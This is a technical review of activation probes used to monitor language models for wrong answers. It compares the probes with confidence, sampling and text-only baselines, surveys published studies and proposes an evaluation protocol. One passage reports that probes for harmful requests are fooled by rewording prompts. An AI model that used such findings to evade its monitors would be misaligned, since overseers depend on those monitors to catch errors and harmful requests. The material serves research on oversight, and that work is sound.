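Almost any working probe improves on a weak enough baseline, so a gain means little until readers know what the baseline contained. A probe can be compared with rivals, which are monitors an overseer could run instead, or with controls, which help explain the probe's score. Controls could not replace the probe because they use invented labels or information that isn't available when a new answer arrives.

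The table lists the comparisons roughly from easiest to hardest, though the order varies between datasets. An overseer who has several rival methods available should combine them into one baseline.

| Comparison | Type | What could still explain a gain over it |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Control | Anything related to errors, including output confidence |
| One raw confidence number | Rival | Other features of the same probabilities |
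| Classifier fitted to several probability features | Rival | Disagreement among repeated answers |
| Repeated answers, grouped by meaning | Rival | The topic or wording of the question |
| Classifier trained on the prompt and answer | Rival | How hard the question is |
| Question difficulty | Control | Parts of the output that simple features miss |
| Trained reader of the final layer | Rival | Information in earlier layers or at other positions |

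### Random labels and control tasks

A probe trained on shuffled labels has an average AUROC of 0.5 on new answers. Beating it shows only that the activations are related to errors in some way.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more demanding version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. A flexible probe might do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag, even if ELMo represented no grammar. So they built a control task that assigned each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

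A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag.

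Control tasks need a property that recurs, as words do. Each test question may appear only once, so researchers have to use another recurring property, such as topic or position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning let a model recover the answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

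A probe can pass a control task without improving on output confidence. Suppose a probe only reproduced the top-token probability, and that this probability predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.80. The probe would score about 0.50 on random labels, giving it a good selectivity of about 0.30, but its conditional gain over confidence would be zero.

Selectivity and accuracy can also favour different layers. In ELMo, a probe on the first layer was more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Two years later, Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing, partly to determine what the layers contained beyond the identity of the word.

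### Probabilities and repeated answers

Many studies compare a probe with one raw confidence number. This favours the probe, because only the probe is trained on graded answers. A fairer baseline is a classifier trained on the same graded answers, using several features of the token probabilities, such as their average, minimum, variance and trend over the answer.

A classifier on several log-probability features can be a much stronger baseline than the average log-probability. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested both on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields with labelled answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average had an AUROC of 0.56 and the classifier had 0.76. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would clearly beat the average but do worse than the classifier.

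Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The overseer asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Simple comparison of the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, so Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Another model groups the answers that imply one another, and the researcher computes the entropy over groups:

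H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose ten samples name the author of *The Origin of Species* as "Charles Darwin" five times, "Darwin" three times and "Charles Robert Darwin" twice. The entropy over wordings is 1.03, but semantic entropy is 0 because all ten refer to the same person. If five samples instead named Darwin, three named Wallace and two named Huxley, semantic entropy would be 1.03.

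Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, which are common among tuned models' confident mistakes. It also takes a lot of computation. In PARALLAX, a different method that checks ten extra samples for contradictions took about ten minutes of processor time per prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model, while a simple probe took about a tenth of a second once the activations were available. A probe that only matches repeated sampling may therefore still be useful as a way to get the same information with less computation.

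### What the text gives away

A classifier can often predict a model's errors from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

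A question's topic can predict errors if, for example, the model is better at science than at history. The question's format can too, because guessing succeeds half the time on questions with two options and almost never on open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete and mark certain kinds of correct answer as wrong.

To see how much the results depended on topic, Seo and colleagues split ParaRel, a set of factual questions, so that no topic appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B. Confidence is calculated from the model's first-token probabilities after it is told to answer in one word.

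| Predictor | Topics shared | Topics kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Question text alone | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Output confidence | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Probe | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Confidence and probe together | 0.890 | 0.761 |

The probe improves on output confidence by 0.197 when the training and test questions share topics, but by only 0.030 when they don't. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a gain of 0.164 with shared topics becomes a loss of 0.037 with separate ones. Most of the apparent gain on ParaRel therefore came from learning which topics the model is bad at, which a text classifier could also learn.

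Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used prompt-only baselines as the main standard of comparison. Kazei asked small models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Four logistic regressions predicted the outcome without using activations. The first used the words of the question, and the second used simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added both the subject area and the question's difficulty category.

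Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of the questions correctly, so always predicting failure was right 70.0% of the time. The probe was right 82.4% of the time, about 12 points better than always predicting failure but only 2.4 points better than the strongest prompt-only baseline, which reached 80.0%. The probe beat that baseline by 3.0 points on facts from before the cutoff, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure facts alone. But on two other datasets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added much more, improving on the prompt-only baselines by 21 to 25 points.

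The difficulty category is a control, since a person assigned it to each question in advance. It is informative because Qwen got 62% of the well-known facts right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the later ones. A finer measure would be how often other models fail the same question. Controlling for difficulty needs particular care in long reasoning problems. If a probe beats such a control, it can tell right answers from wrong ones among equally hard questions. A probe that doesn't may be measuring the question more than anything specific to the model, though it may still be useful because an overseer seldom has a difficulty rating for a new question.

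Probes for harmful requests also depend on wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by replacing the bomb in "How to make a bomb" with bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged no more than about 17%. The probes had learned to detect the phrasing typical of harmful datasets more than whether a request was harmful.

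The right text baseline depends on the claim. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

Share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 0.8, a probe with an R² of 0.6 covers half the gap between floor and ceiling when the floor is 0.4, but only 9% of it when the floor is 0.58. Garg applied a floor computed from text to four influential claims about what language models represent: where places are, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and what kind of person the user is. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

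The ceiling matters when researchers compare gains across datasets. In one of Garg's simulations, a change in the data cut a probe's conditional gain in R² from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain had shrunk by almost the same proportion, so the probe still captured about 95% of it. When a probe predicts wrong answers, however, nobody knows the true ceiling, and underestimating it makes the probe look better than it is.

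### PARALLAX: when the dataset contains the answer

PARALLAX is the largest test of these problems, covering 22 detectors, 12 models and six datasets. The detectors are meant to flag hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, so a detector can succeed by recognising how the false answers are worded.

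Hussain and Kantarcioglu checked for this with a score based on the word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer. The score uses no activations or probabilities. It works only as a control, not as a monitor, because it requires the correct answer. The table gives its AUROC on four of the datasets, along with some of the detectors' results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
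|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap check | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Classifier on log-probability features | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Contradictions among ten samples | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA (probe on one layer) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (probe on differences between layers) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, the word-overlap check did better than either probe. When the researchers replaced the supplied answers with freely generated ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They count only RAGTruth and HaluBench as sets of freely generated answers. On RAGTruth, where answers should be faithful to source documents, both probes scored slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, although their results also list 0.78 for a detector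 based on how activations vary between samples.

SAPLMA and DRIFT did perform well on HaluBench, with an average AUROC of about 0.88 across the twelve models. Detectors that do not learn from labelled answers scored 0.68 or lower on Llama-3.3-70B. But HaluBench may also contain text cues. The study describes the word-overlap check as near chance on freely generated answers, yet reports that it scored 0.77 on HaluBench.

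PARALLAX did not test whether the surviving probes add to probability features. Its only combined model joined four activation-based detectors and left out the log-probability classifier. SAPLMA's lead of 0.15 over that classifier still implies a gain over those features on this dataset, but it is unknown how much of the gain would remain after adding a classifier trained on the questions and answers. HaluBench also has 250 right answers and 250 wrong ones for every model, which suggests that all twelve models were given ready-made answers. If so, the log-probabilities measure how likely someone else's text is under the model, not the model's confidence in an answer it generated.

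### A trained reader of the final layer

The hardest baseline to beat is a classifier trained on the final layer's activations, or on all the logits, with the same labels and as much care as the probe. The logits are computed directly from those activations, so if adding a middle-layer probe to this classifier improves its predictions, the gain cannot come merely from extracting more information from the output distribution at that position.

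Kazei found activations more useful for predicting whether Qwen would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, where they beat the best prompt-only baseline by 7.4 points. But the probe worked best on the final layer, and when Kazei translated its weights into tokens, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probability of "As" as the first token might predict refusals about as well. If so, the probe adds little or no information beyond the output, despite its large gain over the prompt.

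### Leakage and the choice of layer

Keeping all answers to one question in the same fold does not prevent every leak. Many datasets generate questions from templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1968?" and the same question for 1969. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe can learn the template's error rate. Kazei's questions came from 21 files, most of them templated, and questions from the same file could fall in different folds. Kazei argues that this helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not rerun the test with each file confined to one fold.

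Leakage can also hide a probe's gain over a baseline. In Li and colleagues' main split for the identifier task, the same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so a text classifier could memorize which ones did not exist. For Qwen, the identifier strings alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left the probe little room to improve. On identifiers absent from the training data, the baseline would probably be weaker, and the probe's gain could be quite different.

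Choosing the best layer on the test data biases the result towards the probe. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of 0.041. If 29 layers gave independent results, the best of them would average about 0.58. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias is smaller, but it still matters when gains are small. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of four prompt-only baselines. A test with shuffled labels indicated that margins of about one point are not evidence of a gain.

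### A protocol

1. Define the criterion and the grading method. Make sure that the grader does not see the confidence or probe scores.
2. List everything the overseer will have when the decision is due, such as the prompt, the answer, 20 log-probabilities per token or five repeated samples. These are the inputs to the baseline. If the probe is to run before the model answers, leave out the answer.
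3. Before seeing any labels, fix the layer and token position, or the rule for choosing them within the training data. Also fix the types of classifier, the way of grouping questions, the main comparison and the smallest gain worth having.
4. Let the monitored model write its own answers. Record the text, probabilities and activations in the same run.
5. Check the dataset. Train a classifier on the questions alone, and measure the word overlap between the answers and the answer key. If either nearly solves the task, change the dataset or report the problem beside every result.
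6. Split the data by question, template and source document. Then repeat the test with whole topics held out.
7. Tune the baseline as carefully as the probe, and confirm that it does about as well as its best single component. Li and colleagues allowed a shortfall of at most 0.02 in AUROC, a limit they set before looking at the labels. Without this check, a badly combined baseline can produce a gain by itself.
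8. Add the probe's out-of-fold scores to make the fused model. Repeat the comparison with a trained final-layer reader in the baseline, if the overseer could run one. Also rerun the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which should give a gain close to zero.
9. Report four figures from the same test answers: the baseline, the probe alone, the fused model, and the gain with its confidence interval, computed by resampling whole groups of related questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, Li and colleagues report 0.769, 0.792, 0.808 and a gain of 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052).

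## Do probes improve the prediction of wrong answers?

Few studies of wrong answers follow all of these steps, and the early ones mostly tested probes alone. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network called SAPLMA to tell true statements from false ones using activations from a single layer. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared linear probes with output confidence on ten datasets. The probes did better than output confidence when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, but rarely when they were tested on a different one.

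Within a dataset, the results depended on where the probe read the activations. Orgad and colleagues found that probes did best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.76 at the end of the question, while the best measure based on logits had 0.75. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe had 0.83 and the logit measure 0.79. The probes added information to a single confidence number, since they ranked answers better than it did, but only the probes had been trained on graded answers.

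To test transfer, the researchers trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared their AUROC with that of the best logit measure. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probes rarely beat the logit measure, even though the test favoured them. It used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and it credited a probe even if it ranked the answers backwards. Some probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Otherwise, an overseer without graded answers from the task at hand would have gained little from the probes.

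### Adding a probe to everything in the output

Orgad's comparison used one output signal at a time, whereas Li and colleagues combined many in the two cybersecurity tasks described earlier. On the identifier-recall task, Qwen2.5-7B gave 8,664 usable answers, 8% of them wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B gave 8,810, 4% of them wrong. On the multiple-choice task, each model gave about 1,750 answers, with error rates of 18% and 19%.

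The inputs to the output-side baseline fell into five groups: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and generation signals, which include token log-probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated answers. A logistic regression converted each group into a score, and another combined the five scores. The fused model added a sixth score from a linear probe and was otherwise built the same way. All scores were out-of-fold, and answers to the same prompt stayed together in every split.

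| Model and task | Baseline | Fused model | Gain (95% interval) | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 24% |
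| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) | 17% |

Li and colleagues do not report the last column, which is calculated from their figures. It divides the gain by 1 minus the baseline's AUROC, as in the earlier calculation for Qwen. The absolute gains are about 10 to 18 times as large on multiple choice as on identifiers, but these shares differ much less between the two tasks.

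The last two rows show how an incomplete baseline can inflate a gain. At first, the multiple-choice baseline contained only the text of the option the model chose, typically about 32 characters. This left out little for Qwen, which usually replied with a single letter. Llama usually wrote an explanation, with a median length of 886 characters, which an overseer would also have. Adding the explanations improved the baseline but barely changed the fused model, so about a third of Llama's original gain came from information already in the response. The text classifier only counted words and short strings of characters, so a stronger reader, such as another language model, might find more of the probe's information in the explanation.

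Leaving out the generation signals had a much larger effect. Without them, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.8198 to 0.5684 and the fused model fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251, so the gain from adding the probe rose from 0.0289 to 0.2567. Llama's gain also rose, to 0.2221, and its fused model also got worse. A researcher who compared the probe only with text would therefore report a gain for Qwen nearly nine times as large, even though the fused model was worse at predicting errors.

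Qwen's baseline also had a small flaw on multiple choice, where the generation signals alone had an AUROC of 0.8256 and all five groups together had 0.8198. The other four groups performed close to chance, and including them seems to have added mostly noise. The fused model's lead over the generation signals alone is 0.0231, compared with 0.0289 over all five groups. Li and colleagues had allowed for a shortfall of this size, and the fused model still beat every group.

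The gain also depended on the type of probe. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network modelled on SAPLMA reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0095. The activations and the baseline were the same, so a researcher who had tried only the neural network could have wrongly concluded that the activations added nothing. A method based on decision trees had a larger gain of 0.0228, but it did not beat the linear probe either.

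### Could the baseline have memorised the answers?

The baseline could memorise which identifiers did not exist, and this may have hidden some of the probe's gain. Li and colleagues tried to split the answers so that no identifier appeared in both the training and test sets, but they could not do this for Qwen because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of its answers into one group.

They ran a weaker test instead. They divided the identifiers into five blocks, labelled each answer using only the identifiers in its assigned block, and tested on one block at a time. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.8094, and the probe's gain rose to 0.0285 (0.0142 to 0.0434), or 15% of the remaining distance to 1, nearly the same as its gain on multiple choice. Changing the labels also changed the task, so the two identifier results are not strictly comparable. Even so, the larger gain suggests that the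 gain of 0.0016 in the main test is due more to memorisable identifiers than to weak activations.

### Models on which confidence beats the probe

In the comparison by Roy and colleagues described earlier, output confidence beat the probe on the five largest of the seven models. The researchers used questions from TriviaQA and measured output confidence as the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length. The table gives the AUROC of confidence, of the best probe at any of the first five positions, and of the probe that ran before the model wrote its first token.

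| Model | Parameters | Output confidence | Best probe | Probe before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.645 | 0.677 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.730 | 0.705 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.603 |
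| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.752 | 0.671 | 0.630 |

Confidence had its widest lead over the probe, 0.101, on Pythia-6.9B, but the abstract gives 0.157 for the same comparison. Choosing the best of five positions favoured the probe, so the comparison probably understates confidence's lead.

We can't conclude from these figures that the probes added nothing, because Roy and colleagues never built a fused model. They describe the two signals as partly independent and suggest combining them, but leave this to later work. We can estimate how large a gain they could have missed by using the earlier formula for normally distributed scores. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs correspond to separations between right and wrong answers of 1.00 standard deviations for confidence and 0.58 for the probe. If the two scores were uncorrelated among right answers and among wrong ones, a fused model would reach an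 AUROC of 0.794, a gain of 0.033 over confidence alone. If they correlated at 0.58 within each group, the probe would add nothing. Roy and colleagues do not report that correlation.

Roy's probes may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Orgad and colleagues used the same trivia dataset and models of about the same size, but their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for Roy's. The models and grading differed, so no single cause is certain, but Roy's team trained each probe on only about 400 questions and read the first five positions regardless of where the answer appeared. Orgad's team located the answer and read the probe there, which alone raised the AUROC for Mistral by 0.09 compared with reading at the end of the question.

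### Warnings before the model answers

Roy and colleagues argue that a probe's main advantage is timing, since it can flag a question before the model has written anything. Probes applied at that point had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 on the five largest models. They report that for some models the signal is strongest before the first token. From there to the fifth position they probed, the AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 on Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012) and from 0.630 to 0.601 on Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038).

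The evidence for that decline is weak. The p-values come from t-tests across five cross-validation folds, and such tests give too many false positives. The paper also states that the result for Pythia-1.4B survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, but the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, to pass.

Output confidence is also available earlier than the researchers suggest. An answer's log-probability can be computed only once there is an answer, but the model computes the probabilities of the first token from the activations at the end of the prompt, so the entropy of those probabilities is available at the same time as the probe's score. A probe that runs before the model answers still has to improve on that entropy.

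Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, made this comparison using physics problems. They wrote 155 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set differ only in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and software checks that the correct answer stays the same. A set counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which cuts its probability by about 40% or more. On Qwen2.5-7B, half of the 140 sets in the main test were sensitive.

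Sensitivity and error are different criteria. In one set of four versions of a problem, the correct torque was 6.928 newton metres, and the prompt also mentioned a separate wrench producing 6.9. Mentioning that number lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 10, but Qwen answered all four versions incorrectly. In other sets, Qwen's confidence changed but its answer stayed correct. The study is therefore indirect evidence about errors, though sensitive problems tend to be hard.

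The researchers tested the monitors on 135 sets, 70 of them sensitive. In the table, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better in every column except AUROC. The last column gives the share of sensitive sets that a monitor misses when it falsely flags 10% of the stable ones.

| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Sensitive sets missed |
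|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Nine measures, including entropy | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Nine measures and activations | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

The probe scored 0.033 higher than entropy, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding activations to the nine measures raised AUROC by 0.067, but the interval, −0.001 to 0.137, just includes zero. With only 135 sets, the data are compatible with both no gain and a large one.

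The estimate of 0.067 is probably too high. The nine-measure baseline did worse than entropy, one of its own inputs, so part of the gain only made up for a badly combined baseline. The fused model beat entropy alone by 0.045, and Mishra and colleagues give no interval for that difference. They also picked the best of 28 layers for the probe without adjusting the interval for that choice, and 71% of the test sets shared a template cluster with sets used in training. At the one threshold they report, entropy caught 25 of the 70 sensitive sets, while the probe and the fused model each caught 20, despite the fused model's higher AUROC.

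### Do probes give better probabilities?

An overseer may want an accurate probability of error as well as a good ranking. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied when to use a model's answer and when to use a person's, which depends on comparing how likely each is to be right. They compared two probes on the model Qwen3.5-9B with four signals from its outputs: its stated confidence, agreement among five sampled answers, the entropy of its answers, and a measure they call "computed confidence".

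The table gives results before and after Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit a logistic curve that converts a score into a probability.

| Signal | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.198 | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0.072 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.039 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.222 | 0.197 | 0.130 | 0.037 |
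| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.221 | 0.020 |
| Entropy | 0.663 | 0.189 | 0.629 | 0.025 |
| Computed confidence | 0.255 | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.016 |

Before Platt scaling, the linear probe's Brier score was 0.024 better than that of the best output signal. After scaling, it was only 0.003 better, and the probe's calibration error was the worst of the six. Most of the probe's initial advantage therefore came from being fitted to graded answers, and Platt scaling fits the other signals to graded answers too. A study that reports only unscaled scores can make a probe look much better than a signal that would nearly match it after fitting two parameters.

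Even the scaled figures may understate every method's calibration error. For the output signals on other models, Shi and colleagues found that scaling reduced calibration error to 0.04–0.09 across all datasets combined, but it remained 0.14–0.18 within individual datasets. Overestimates on one task can cancel underestimates on another when datasets are combined, so an overseer who works on a single task would see the larger error.

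The comparison does not measure how much a probe adds to an output signal, because none of the six signals combines the two. It also has no separate baseline built from individual token probabilities. The researchers warn against ranking their trained confidence methods by calibration, because they tested the methods on different questions. Regardless, a difference of 0.003 is too small to support a preference for the probe.

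### How large is the gain, and why do results differ?

Li and colleagues provide the best estimate so far, because theirs is the only one of these studies that compared a broad output-side baseline with a fused model on wrong answers and had enough data to measure the difference. When the baseline included the full response, the gain on multiple choice was 0.039 for Llama and 0.028 for Qwen. For Llama, this means that out of 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the baseline would order about 77 correctly and the fused model about 81. The gains on identifiers were below 0.005, but this is probably because the training and test data overlapped.

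Most of these gains close between 14% and 17% of the remaining distance. The fused model's lead over entropy in the physics study is 16% by the same calculation. This agreement may be a coincidence, since all the figures come from two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the physics figure has no interval. But it suggests that the studies' findings about activations differ less than their headline numbers imply.

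Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The probe for Qwen on multiple choice adds 0.26 to a baseline without generation signals, but only 0.03 to one that includes them. Differences between probes explain some of the rest. On the same trivia dataset, Orgad's probes did better than confidence and Roy's did worse, and changing the classifier nearly eliminated one of Li's gains. It also matters which task the training answers come from, since a probe trained on one task may add nothing on another.

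These averages do not show whether probes catch high-confidence errors, which are the ones overseers most need help with. Li and colleagues planned to measure the gain on identifiers at each level of confidence, but cancelled the analysis because invalid numbers had corrupted the log-probabilities they needed.

Orgad and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the responses. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising when the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for recognising when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The low scores do not directly measure how well a probe detects a confident mistake, because these probes had to separate repeated errors from every other pattern, including other kinds of error. Still, the probes most easily recognised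 scattered answers, which are also the easiest pattern to find by repeated sampling, and the repeated errors that sampling tends to miss were among the hardest for them to recognise.

In a second, more encouraging experiment, the researchers used a probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers, and this improved accuracy on all three tasks. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories, including questions on which the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The probe could therefore sometimes identify a correct answer that the model rarely gave. But the correct answer had to be among the samples, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that the model makes every time.

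## Does the gain depend on which model is monitored?

The best estimates of what a probe adds to output confidence come from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Anyone overseeing a different model needs to know whether those estimates apply to it. Carmichael, an independent researcher, tested 26 models in April 2026 and concluded that a model's architecture and training determine whether its activations contain any warning signal that output confidence lacks. The measurements differ widely between models, but there is weaker evidence that architecture causes the differences or that they matter much to an overseer.

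### Predicting surprise instead of wrong answers

In the main experiments, the models processed Wikipedia articles rather than answering questions. The criterion was the loss at each token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Confidence predicts much of this loss, so Carmichael removed its influence before training the probe. A linear regression predicted each token's loss from the top-token probability and the activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector at the probed layer. A token's label was 1 if its actual loss was above the predicted loss and 0 otherwise, which split the tokens roughly in half. Carmichael then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

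In four models where Carmichael checked the regression, its weight on top-token probability was close to −5. The next table assumes a constant of 5.5 and ignores the norm.

| Top-token probability | Predicted loss | Loss if the top token was right | Another token gets label 1 if its probability was below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.30 | 0.007 |

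A correct top token gets label 0 in every row. In the first row, no other token can have a probability above 0.1, so every wrong top token gets label 1. In the other rows, a wrong top token gets label 1 only if the actual token was also improbable. The label therefore mostly records whether the model's first choice was wrong, given how confident it was.

High loss is a much looser criterion than a wrong answer. If a Wikipedia editor wrote "large" where the model gave "big" a higher probability, the loss can be high even though the model made no mistake that an overseer would care about.

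### What is left after each control

Carmichael scores each probe by its partial rank correlation with the loss, controlling for top-token probability and activation norm. A stricter score, the output-controlled residual, also controls for a small neural network's prediction of the loss from the final layer's activations. If the probe still correlates with the loss, it has picked up information about the loss that this network did not.

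| Controls | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Top-token probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same two and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| The same two and the final-layer reader | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.043 |

Across 14 models, controlling for top-token probability and norm removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% on GPT-2 to 75.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Top-token probability accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The remaining correlation is an upper estimate of the new information, because top-token probability is an imperfect measure of uncertainty and controlling for it can leave a spurious partial correlation. On GPT-2, the 0.140 in the last row means the probe explains about 2% of the variation in ranks that the controls left unexplained.

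Even that 2% may be an overestimate, because the final-layer reader seems to be a weak control. Entropy is computed from the final layer and equals the average loss a model would have if the next tokens followed its predicted probabilities. A reader trained to predict loss from that layer should therefore do at least as well as entropy. On Qwen2.5-7B it did worse, with a correlation of 0.137 remaining after controlling for the reader, compared with 0.103 after controlling for entropy. Carmichael found that making the reader up to eight times as wide did not change the result for Qwen, so its size is probably not the problem. The problem may be its training target, since the reader was trained to predict the whole loss, while the probe was trained to predict only the part that confidence leaves unexplained.

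The fairer comparison described earlier is with a final-layer probe trained on the same labels. Carmichael trained one on GPT-2 for another purpose, and it scored 0.282, almost the same as the best middle layer's 0.288. On GPT-2, a classifier trained on all the logits may therefore recover most of the signal. The study doesn't report how much the mid-layer probe adds to the final-layer one.

### Large differences between models

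Carmichael calls a model "collapsed" if its partial correlation is 0.15 or lower, and "healthy" if it is about 0.21 or higher. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Partial correlation | Output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
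| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

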